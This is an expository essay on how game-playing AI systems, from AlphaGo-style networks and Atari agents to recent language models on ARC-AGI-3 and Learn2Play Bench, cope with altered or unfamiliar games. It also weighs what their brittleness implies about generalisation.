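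Zhou and Riis distinguish between a "champion", which can get the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an "expert", which finds the best move in every legal position. In Nim with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking the heap of 2, after which the players can only take single counters in turn. A program that memorised this one move would be a champion without having learned anything about parity. AlphaGo-style programs are trained to win complete games, so it may be unreasonable to expect them to be experts.

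The distinction works less well as a defence of KataGo, because the ring attack begins on an empty board. Pelrine used legal moves to steer the game towards a strange position, so KataGo was not a champion in this sense either. How often rings occur in ordinary games is a poor guide to how often they occur when one player is trying to create them. The objection does hold for KataGo's average strength, which these losses hardly affect.

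Serious oversights can also occur without an attacker. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, the second highest, but its search had not found the checkmate after searching more than a million positions. Nobody had designed the position to fool Leela, but Zhou and Riis chose it because Leela failed, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

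## Changed and unfamiliar games for Atari agents and language models

The failures on rings and in Nim came from programs that learned board games by self-play. Agents that learn single-player Atari games fail in similar ways, sometimes after changes that make the game easier. Language models differ because developers can give them a new rule in writing, and because the models can adjust their play from one attempt to the next without changing their weights.

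### Altered Atari games

Atari agents usually learn by reinforcement learning from the screen image and the score. One of the earliest successful methods was DQN, in which a convolutional network estimates how many points each joystick action will eventually bring. In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues showed that DQN agents played poorly on more complex versions of the games they had trained on. The result did not establish why the agents failed, since people also tend to do worse when a game gets harder.

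Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on changes that should make a game no harder for a person. The games' source code is proprietary, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their toolkit, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of over 30 games, including these:

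- In Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars have stopped.
- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player are gone.
- In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks that the player jumps across line up and stay in place.
- In Space Invaders, the protective shields are one or three pixels further to the right.

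The Pong variation shows how an agent can play well for the wrong reason. In the normal game, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the height of the paddle closely follows the height of the ball. Suppose that an agent estimates the ball's height as

w · b + (1 − w) · e

where b is the height of the ball, e is the height of the opponent's paddle, and w is a weight that the agent learns. As long as e is almost equal to b, every value of w gives almost the same estimate, so training has little reason to prefer the ball over the paddle. If the agent has learned w = 0.2 and the paddle then stops at 80 while the ball is at 30, the estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70. The agent misses by 40.

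Real agents appear to make this kind of mistake. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. The flaw was hard to see because maps of which parts of the picture influenced the agent's choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play. An agent trained by self-play would be less likely to learn this particular shortcut, because its opponent's behaviour changes during training.

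Blüml and colleagues tested five standard types of agent and three that work with the objects on the screen instead of all its pixels. Each had trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed. They measured performance as

(agent's score − random player's score) / (expert human's score − random player's score)

so random play gets 0 and an expert human gets 1. Across 17 games, all eight types of agent did significantly worse on the altered versions. The smallest loss was about 20%, for an object-based type called SCoBots. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the other standard agents, still scored above the human expert on average in the altered games. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so they could hide a complete collapse in a few games.

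Some of the loss may come from the altered games themselves. In Kangaroo, for example, punching monkeys earns points, so removing the monkeys removes a source of points as well as a danger. Blüml and colleagues used a separate random-player score for each altered game, but this doesn't fully correct for the missing points, because a random player rarely earns many of them.

The best check is to test people on the same changes. Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people, eight or nine for each of 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The researchers conclude that people kept up their performance in many of the variations and adapted far better than the agents.

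However, the altered version always came last. People were probably still improving after half an hour of play, which could hide a loss caused by the change. They could also learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The comparison therefore shows that people cope better, but not how much of their advantage comes from understanding the original game rather than learning the new one quickly.

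### Learning during play

In zero-shot transfer, a fixed policy chooses its action from the current position alone, a = π(s). An adaptive player also uses a record h of what has happened so far, a = π(s, h). The weights can stay fixed in both cases, but the adaptive player can act differently when it meets the same position again, because h has grown.

AdA's memory of its earlier attempts is a record of this kind. Fine-tuning can also correct a player's errors, but it usually takes thousands of games, while adaptation during play has to work within a few attempts.

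Playing an unfamiliar game takes several skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on such games, lists four: exploring the game, modeling how it works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

For example, suppose a player serves dishes to a king who refuses any dish containing a particular one of eight ingredients. A dish with four of them rules out half the possibilities whether or not the king eats it, so three well-chosen dishes are enough to identify the ingredient. A player that always serves the first dish on the menu could take much longer, or never find out. To do well, the player must choose some actions for the information they provide and then remember the results.

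### Familiar games with a change

Language models avoid one of the main obstacles for AlphaGo-style networks because they take text as input, and text can describe almost any board or rule. It is still uncertain whether they play the changed game well. The win rates in *GameSmith* are weak evidence on this question because only some of its variants changed a rule.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from small games to larger ones. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker called Kuhn Poker, and a reduced version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. They then tested it on Connect Four, a more complex poker called Leduc Hold'em, and a larger version of Hanabi. The model trained on all three small games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% on the larger Hanabi.

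Self-play therefore helped the model in games it hadn't practised. Some of the improvement could come from making fewer invalid moves, because training also taught the model to state its moves correctly. An invalid answer carried a penalty of 10 points, compared with a maximum reward of about 4 for the game itself. There was no specialist for the larger games to compare the model with, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

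*Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for solving puzzles on small grids, such as crossing a frozen lake without stepping into a hole. One model uses a picture of the puzzle to predict what each action would do. Another writes the rules in a formal language, and an ordinary planning program then solves the puzzle. The system solved 70.0% of new puzzles drawn in a familiar style and 54.1% of those drawn in an unfamiliar one. A change in appearance alone can therefore lower the performance of these models, as it does for Atari agents.

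Hao and colleagues also report that the system transfers to altered rules. But its training data already covered different rules, map sizes and visual styles, so it is more like KataGo, which was trained on many kinds of Go, than like a system tested on a rule change for the first time.

### Turning the rules into code

A language model can also write the rules as a program and leave the choice of moves to a tree search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of a game and records of play, and it wrote Python code for the legal moves and their results. It also wrote code to estimate how good a position is, which takes the place of AlphaZero's value network. For games with hidden information, it wrote code to guess what the player couldn't see.

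Lehrach and colleagues tested their system on ten games, four of which they had invented for the study. In nine, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly. They say that models used this way often make illegal moves and play with little strategic depth.

This design has an advantage over AlphaZero when a game changes, because it doesn't rely on evaluations learned under the old rules. The developer gives the model the new description, and the model writes a new program. However, the evaluations it writes are probably much weaker than a network trained on millions of games. Beating Gemini 2.5 Pro at a board game is also a far lower standard than beating a specialist trained by self-play.

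The program can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) confirms that the method beats direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but finds that accurate predictions in randomly played games do not guarantee good play. For example, if a rule matters in one move out of 1,000, a program that leaves it out still predicts 99.9% of moves correctly. A test of 500 random moves has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61% chance of including no move where the rule matters.

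In a real game, the search looks for the continuation that the program rates highest. If the missing rule makes a losing move look like a winning one, the search will favor that move. The rule may then decide far more games than its frequency in random play suggests, just as rings decide games against KataGo although they are rare in ordinary Go.

### Games that are new to the model

Language models have lost new games to trained opponents even when given the rules. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), models played newly generated games against an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the models' failures were defeats, and only a small share were draws or invalid answers.

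One example is Cross Over, in which players move their pieces one or two steps at a time along a track and win by invading the other side's territory or capturing all its pieces. Playing against a trained agent, OpenAI's o1 captured a piece but left its back line undefended, and one of its pieces never moved. The agent then advanced and won. The contest was uneven because the agent had trained on the games and o1 was new to them. Models have also improved a great deal since o1.

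#### A rulebook that the model writes itself

In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) gave their agent only a list of actions, without the rules. At the end of each game, it learned whether it had won. After every five games, it rewrote a rulebook and a set of strategy notes, then used both to predict the results of its next moves. Wang and colleagues also trained the weights of the underlying model, a version of Qwen3-4B, on the outcomes.

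The agent won 54% of its Minesweeper games on a 5×5 grid with three mines. The same model without this training won 26%, even though it had the correct rules. A version of the agent without a rulebook hardly improved, and a version that wrote its rulebook only once improved at first and then got worse.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues trained the agent on Frozen Lake, a navigation puzzle on a 6×6 grid, and froze its weights, so it had to learn Minesweeper through its notes alone. It reached 46.9%, compared with 53.5% for the agent whose weights were trained on Minesweeper. The test used only 256 games on 32 layouts, so the gap could be due to chance. An AlphaGo-style network could not be tested this way, because it could not accept the new game as input.

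Minesweeper is a famous game, though, so the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of it, and it is doubtful that the agent worked out the rules from nothing. One line of its rulebook also wrongly describes a won game as having no unrevealed squares, although another line correctly implies that the squares with mines must stay unrevealed.

#### Hidden rules that contradict common sense

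*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using 20 newly invented text games with hidden rules, some of which are deliberately counterintuitive. In one office game, players improve their chances of promotion by taking a co-worker's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Players see a goal and a list of possible actions. They get ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others.

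The models' weights never change, so any lasting improvement has to come from the record of earlier attempts. Li and colleagues checked this by erasing the record after each attempt. Without it, Claude Opus 5's average score fell by 5.1 points between the early and late attempts, and Kimi K3's rose by only 0.3. With the full record, Claude Opus 5's rose by 11.4 points and Kimi K3's by 16.9.

The table shows some of the main results, with all scores on a common scale. "Gain" is again the rise from early to late attempts. In the first row, Opus 5 used Anthropic's Claude Code. The models in all other rows used OpenCode, software that lets a model keep files and run programs.

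| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

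Li and colleagues emphasise that top human players reach higher peak scores than any of the models. This is true only of the single best person in each game, chosen afterwards from 21 to 30 college students. Choosing the top scorer this way selects for luck as well as skill. If 25 equally good players had scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of them would score about 20 points above average by chance. The models' scores are averages over three runs and were not selected this way. On the average attempt, the strongest models outscored even the best people.

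People explored more than the models. In the games that stayed the same between attempts, the top three players varied their actions more than the models. After a worse attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. The models were more likely to settle for a strategy that partly worked, but they did better than people where success depended on long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

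Half of the games changed their characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the same underlying rule, which tested whether a model had learned the rule or only which action worked last time. When these details changed, Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement fell only from 4.10 to 3.51 points per attempt, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

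Weaker systems sometimes kept choosing the same position on a menu even after the menu had changed. In one run of a game about feeding a king, GPT-5 Mini chose dishes this way and ignored the king's reactions. As with the shortcut in Pong, the agent relied on something that coincided with success but didn't cause it.

The rates of improvement are not very precise, because each comes from only three runs per game. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 3.72 to 1.78 with OpenCode but rose slightly, from 2.51 to 2.71, with OpenAI's Codex software. Either the software has a large effect on transfer or these numbers vary a lot by chance.

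Keeping a record can also do harm if the model draws the wrong lesson from it. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, after one combination failed, one system wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Knowing the rules isn't always enough. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but filled the safe rooms too early and had none left for a later guest.

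### The claim that language models fail at unseen games

Julian Togelius, a New York University computer scientist who studies AI in games, and his colleagues were much more pessimistic in 2026. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their paper as saying that a language model facing a game it has not seen before meets with "almost certain failure". *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary by NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, gives their reasons. Language models train mostly on text, not on sequences of game positions and actions, and their successes at well-known games often depend on software built for that particular game.

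One proposed test would require a system to win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a person needs. Popular Science reports that a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game that most people would work out in under ten hours.

Poor results in games don't always come from unfamiliarity. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested language models on Zork, a well-documented text adventure from 1977. The models completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. Zork requires a player to keep track of places and plans over a long period, and models can fail at this even in games they know well.

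#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, turn-based games, tests the claim by Togelius and colleagues more directly. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the set in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. That result fitted the claim very well.

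In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8% on the same harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves.

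Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different tests. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is the progress between the models, and the further rise to 99.9% comes from better memory.

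Memory had a very large effect. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness with maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense the conversation. Some of the low scores earlier in 2026 therefore probably came from models losing track of what they had discovered, rather than failing to discover it.

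Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed that level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The comparison does not include the model's computation between actions. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while each human participant received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed.

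As it adapted, Astra kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps it planned to take, using a compact shorthand it invented along the way. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others for fighting guards and predicting the routes of moving patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. This is similar to the method of Lehrach and colleagues, except that Astra had to discover the rules by playing.

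These results show that the best language models no longer face "almost certain failure" on every kind of unseen game. They are weaker evidence of how far this ability extends, partly because some ARC-AGI-3 games are public and later models may have practised on similar ones. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and lack the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

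ARC-AGI-3 does not test how well a model plays an altered board game against a specialist with millions of games of practice. A model may quickly work out the rules of a new game and still play it far worse than such a specialist. The test that Togelius and colleagues propose is also much harder than ARC-AGI-3, partly because many popular video games last for dozens of hours and require quick reactions, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 game waits while the model thinks.

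## What the brittleness shows about generalisation in learned systems

Language models can now adapt to some unfamiliar games that an AlphaGo-style network could not accept as input, so the failures of AlphaGo-style programs can't be assumed to apply to all learned systems. But three critiques published between 2016 and 2019 drew general lessons from such programs, mostly before anyone had measured how well the programs transfer.

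### The critics' case

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that a skilled Go player can adapt to variants of the game without relearning it, because people think of Go as a contest with a goal and rules, and of their strategy as a response to both. People have invented versions for boards from 9×9 to 38×38, for cubes and Möbius strips, and for a map of the English city of Milton Keynes. In another variant, NoGo, the first player to capture a stone loses. Lake and colleagues expected AlphaGo's policy and value to carry over much less flexibly, and called its inability to adapt on its own "a sign that it does not understand the game as humans do". This was a prediction, since they did not test AlphaGo on any variant.

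"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" estimates that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo learned from 100 million or more, at least 2,000 times as many.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on what programmers build in. He describes a system's abilities as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, which would leave almost nothing in a, r and k. Marcus objects that its programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board and the rules. Because much of this was specific to Go, he thought the program might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of another size or shape, or to lose on purpose.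 AlphaZero's success in three games suggested to him that the same method might master other two-player games without luck or hidden information. For tasks less like these, he saw less and less reason to expect success.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill from the efficiency with which a system acquires it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program may have acquired the same skill in a different way, so we can't infer from its skill that it could have learned other things too.

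Probabilities make the difference clearer. Let S mean that a player is superb at chess, and G that the player is good at learning new games in general. Observing S multiplies the odds of G by

P(S | G) / P(S | not G)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 good learners becomes a superb chess player, but only 1 in 100,000 other people does. Good learners are then 100 times as likely to become superb, so a person's skill at chess is strong evidence of a general ability to learn. But with enough self-play, a program may become superb whether or not it could learn another game quickly. A program without that general ability is then about as likely to become superb as one with it, so the program's skill is hardly any evidence of the ability.

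Chollet says that developers can increase a program's skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it more training data. His example is a program that stores a table of situations, each with a suitable action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would generalise only as far as its measure of similarity allowed. Chollet regarded the deep learning systems of 2019 as much the same in principle. OpenAI Five, for instance, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, yet players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

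Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, after accounting for a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The dispute matters little here, because Chollet's point about evidence requires only that training can raise a system's skill at one task without making it better at others.

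Together, the three critiques suggest an argument that none of them makes in full:

1. Superhuman players fail after changes that people absorb.
2. A player that had the game's general concepts would not fail in this way.
3. The failures come from the learning method, not from the choice to train on one game.
4. Other learned systems share that method.

The conclusion is that high performance on a task is weak evidence of competence on nearby tasks.

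### How well people absorb changes

Networks fail after some changes. Soemers and colleagues moved networks between standard and reversed 11×11 Hex, and the networks scored 0% without further training. But Gao and colleagues' 13×13 Hex network played about as well on a 9×9 board as a network trained on that size, and Gomoku networks played almost as well after being moved between 13×13 and 19×19 boards. Most of these networks had far less training than DeepMind's, so the results are weak evidence about superhuman players. KataGo is superhuman, and it may still be stronger than any person on a 25×25 board, despite losing an estimated 175 Elo points there.

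Much less is known about how people adapt to such changes. Lake and colleagues support their claim about Go with a list of variants rather than an experiment. Their other main example is the Atari game Frostbite. Two of the researchers watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then, within 15 to 20 minutes of practice, reached scores comparable to or better than those of the human expert in DeepMind's DQN study. DQN had played for about 924 hours and reached less than 10% of human-level performance.

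This small, informal test suggests that people learn a new game much faster. It doesn't measure how well someone who has mastered a game plays an altered version. Lake and colleagues conjecture that a competent Frostbite player could easily switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice block exactly once.

People also tend to face weaker opponents when the board or rules change. A transferred network usually plays against a specialist, but a professional who tries Go on a Möbius strip will mostly meet other newcomers to that board. Suppose the change leaves the professional 300 Elo points below someone who had trained on that board for years, which gives an expected score of only 15% against that specialist. If no such specialist exists, the professional keeps beating weaker newcomers and seems to have adapted perfectly.

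The altered Atari games of Blüml and colleagues allow a more direct comparison between people and agents. The people coped better, but only they could learn during the test.

Chollet himself describes a change that people handle badly. They are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple method that repeatedly picks the farthest point. As in reversed Hex, only the goal changes. His explanation is that people find short routes with perceptual abilities that evolved for navigation, which are little help with the opposite task.

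It is therefore plausible that people adapt easily to many variants of Go, but they don't adapt easily to every change, and nobody has measured their adaptation in the same way as the networks'.

### Concepts and habits

A system can learn the right concepts and still fail because it lacks a piece of information. Even if AlphaGo Zero always correctly identified which groups were alive and predicted who would own each point, it would misjudge close games after a change in komi, because its input doesn't include komi.

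Habits can also get in the way of sound concepts, and human experts provide some evidence of this. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a 1989 study in which Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play modified versions of the card game bridge against a computer. Some changes were perceptual, affecting how the game looked, and others altered its deeper structure. Renaming the suits, for example, would be a perceptual change, while letting the loser of each round play first in the next one, instead of the winner, would be structural because it would change which plans work.

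The experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to the deep changes, while the perceptual changes impaired the novices more. The usual explanation is that the experts had more procedures to suppress, and that these had become automatic, which made them hard to replace with new ones.

However, the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. If experts fell from 90 points to 70 and novices from 40 to 35, for example, the experts would lose four times as many points but still score twice as high. Novices may lose less partly because they have less skill to lose.

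The parallel with neural networks is closest in the policy, which gives a high probability to moves that worked under the old rules. It is weaker in other respects. The experts kept their advantage over beginners, whereas one of Fujita's Connect 4 networks became weaker than a search with no network after transfer to a larger board. People can also keep learning as they play, so their results are more like early fine-tuning than zero-shot transfer.

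Bilalić and colleagues object to calling the bridge players inflexible experts because, in their view, changing the rules creates a new game, at which nobody in the experiment was an expert. The same objection would apply to a network that loses after a rule change, so anyone who accepts it only for people needs to explain why programs are different.

Chess players provide evidence without any change of rules. In an experiment by Saariluoma that Bilalić and colleagues describe, one group saw problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The better one made up only 11% of the solutions they chose. A matched group saw the same problems with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of its members found the better one. The first group could have found the better solution, but the familiar one kept them from seeing it.

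Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. A familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations less skilled. Stronger experts were less susceptible, which suggests that great skill doesn't inevitably make people rigid.

These players surely had general concepts of bridge or chess, so a player can have such concepts and still fail. It is more reasonable to expect such a player to stay ahead of a beginner and recover quickly. Some transferred networks do this, but others, such as those from large Diagonal Hex boards, clearly don't.

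### Blaming the learning method

KataGo learned by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero, but it can play on many board sizes and under many rule sets. The learning method therefore does not explain the failures. Much of the brittleness to these changes comes from training on only one board size and rule set.

Critics can reply that Wu had to foresee the variations. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which means handling situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. If KataGo plays well on a 13×13 board at an unusual komi, it may be generalising in the system-centric sense. But this isn't developer-aware generalisation, because Wu chose the range of board sizes and made komi an input.

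A board with joined edges would be a better test, because Wu did not design KataGo for such a board. The official networks' play on 25×25 boards is an intermediate case, since they were trained on boards no larger than 19×19 but their convolutional design lets them play on larger ones. Chollet says that people can generalise in both senses, since they cope with situations that their ancestors never met.

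KataGo shows that the method can produce a program that plays many variants, though someone may have to choose those variants first. Whether this is a fault in the method depends on the program's purpose. A Go program that handles every board size people use is flexible enough for Go players, even if it can't play on a board joined into a Möbius strip.

The critics also disagree about what is wrong. Marcus would build in different machinery, such as ways of representing objects, sets and causes. Chollet mainly objects to optimising for skill at a task that developers know in advance. Lake and colleagues want systems to build a model of how the world works, which the systems can then combine with any new goal.

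AlphaZero already does half of what Lake and colleagues ask, because its search uses exact rules that a programmer can replace. The network's value estimates are harder to adapt, even when the goal is just reversed. Suppose a Hex board has two empty cells left and Black is to move. Black can win under the normal goal by taking cell A, which connects Black's sides, or under the reversed goal by taking cell B, which forces White to take A and connect White's sides.

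In standard Hex, the value for Black is +1, because Black takes A and wins. In reversed Hex, it is also +1, because Black takes B and White has to make the losing connection. Reversing the sign of the old value would wrongly give −1. The old value is based on both sides pursuing the old goal, so a system needs to work out how they would play under the new one.

The ring attack might seem like stronger evidence against the method, because programs from several teams share the weakness. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers behind the attack say that two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also seem to misjudge positions with rings. They had seen this in a video but had not yet tested it. They add that some specialists in multi-agent systems consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a player exploitable.

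These programs probably share a lack of examples as well as a method, so their shared flaw doesn't show how much is due to the method and how much to the training positions. The repairs to KataGo don't show this either, because adding examples helped but did not stop new attacks.

### From game players to other systems

Nearly all neural networks, including AlphaGo Zero's, learn by reducing an average loss over their training examples, which does not guarantee good performance in situations far from those examples. Whether a network fails there depends largely on how varied the examples are and what the system can do with new information.

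AlphaZero is also an unusual example of deep learning. Marcus calls it and its predecessors hybrids, because they combine neural networks with tree search, an older technique that programmers write by hand. He considers this close to the kind of design he had been recommending. If he is right, AlphaZero's successes and failures do not transfer directly to systems that rely on a network alone.

Broad pretraining is the most important difference between AlphaZero and current language models. Lake and colleagues anticipated the objection that people learn games quickly only because they have years of experience with other things, and that a network with similar experience might do as well. They agreed that people draw on this experience and said that this was their point. But they doubted that training on many related tasks would by itself make conventional networks generalise like humans. They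 were also unsure that more data and computing power would be enough, though they thought the idea was worth exploring further.

Language models have since provided a very large-scale test of that idea. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3. This result is especially relevant because the ARC series began with puzzles in Chollet's 2019 paper, which he designed to measure the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. The score is strong evidence that systems based on neural networks can handle tasks their developers did not foresee.

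*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A high score also doesn't establish efficiency in his sense, which would have to account for the enormous amount of text and practice that went into the model.

Success through pretraining wouldn't refute everything Lake and colleagues say. They allowed that a system could acquire the ingredients of human-like learning from experience instead of having programmers build them in. If Astra builds a model of each new game, as its notes and programs suggest, it may succeed partly by doing what they recommended.

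### What developers need to test

The more cautious conclusion is that developers should test a system under the conditions in which people will use it. It assumes only that some systems do well on one task and badly on a similar one, and that the score on the first task doesn't reveal which systems these are. Fujita's small-board networks, for example, were strong on their own boards but far behind the specialists on the larger ones. The advice would be sound whatever caused the problem, and even if people had it too.

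A system's score on the original game is still some evidence of how well it will play a changed version. On the 6×6 board, Fujita's 8×8 Othello network was 240 points stronger than plain search but 144 points weaker than the network trained on that board. Its skill at 8×8 Othello was a good reason to expect competent play on the smaller board, but not the best play. A claim that the original score is "weak evidence" should therefore specify the level of play expected as well as the nearby task.

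Chollet accepts that performance on a specific task is the right measure for a system whose whole purpose is to handle that task as specified. A developer who needs a system only to play standard chess doesn't have to test it on Chess960. If customers may change the rules, the developer should test the system on those changes and keep some of them out of training. Once the system has trained on all the test variants, good results no longer show how it copes with a new one.

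Testing becomes harder when nobody can list in advance the conditions a system will face, as in Chollet's examples, such as self-driving cars and household robots. Suppose a system completes 3,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure. The developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only under conditions like those in the test. That estimate doesn't cover a new kind of road or a person trying to make the system fail.

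After Pelrine's victories in 2023, Marcus wrote that we can never be sure that deep learning systems can extend what they know to new circumstances. He linked the defeats to the problems of driverless cars and the errors of chatbots. There is good evidence for his warning against assuming that these systems can generalise, but no finite set of tests could make us sure that a person can either. For a particular use, it is more helpful to know how often a system fails, how serious the failures are and whether someone can notice them in time.

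### Whether the systems learn general concepts

A much stronger conclusion is that such systems learn no general concepts at all. To support it, critics would have to show that missing concepts cause the failures, rather than incomplete inputs, habits from earlier training or the lack of a chance to learn. They would also have to explain the cases where knowledge does carry over.

Several results suggest that some of what these systems learn does generalise. The chess network still made mostly legal moves in Horde without search, and the standard Hex network was a good starting point for learning reversed Hex. KataGo judges the safety of most groups well enough to beat professionals, and its errors in the ring positions disappeared when Wu broke the ring.

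Generality is also a matter of degree. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the African savanna and can also climb Mount Everest, but they would be useless on Venus. Similarly, people navigate very well in two dimensions, less well in three and effectively not at all in four. If a concept had to work everywhere to be general, people would have no general concept of space.

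A more defensible claim is that self-play produces concepts that work over a limited range, which may end where a person's would still work. The best example is KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. The rules are unchanged and all the information it needs is visible on the board, so neither a new goal nor a missing input can explain the error.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats KataGo's failure to learn robust versions of basic concepts, such as liberties and living groups, as apparent evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts, including those that people use. The writer had been certain that Go programs would learn these concepts robustly, since Go is a simple game with few concepts. The hypothesis matters for AI safety because, if it were true, it would be easier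 to tell what an AI system had learned and to specify goals in terms it shared with people.

One game-playing program is limited evidence about such a broad hypothesis, and the writer left open how serious the problem was. KataGo might almost have the human concepts, with one or two errors that further training could remove, or it might have so many errors that attackers would always find another. Later experiments by Tseng and colleagues make the first possibility less likely, because new attacks beat every defence they tried. Most of those attacks were variations on the ring, though, and the gift attack is the clearest sign that KataGo's errors extend to other parts of the game.
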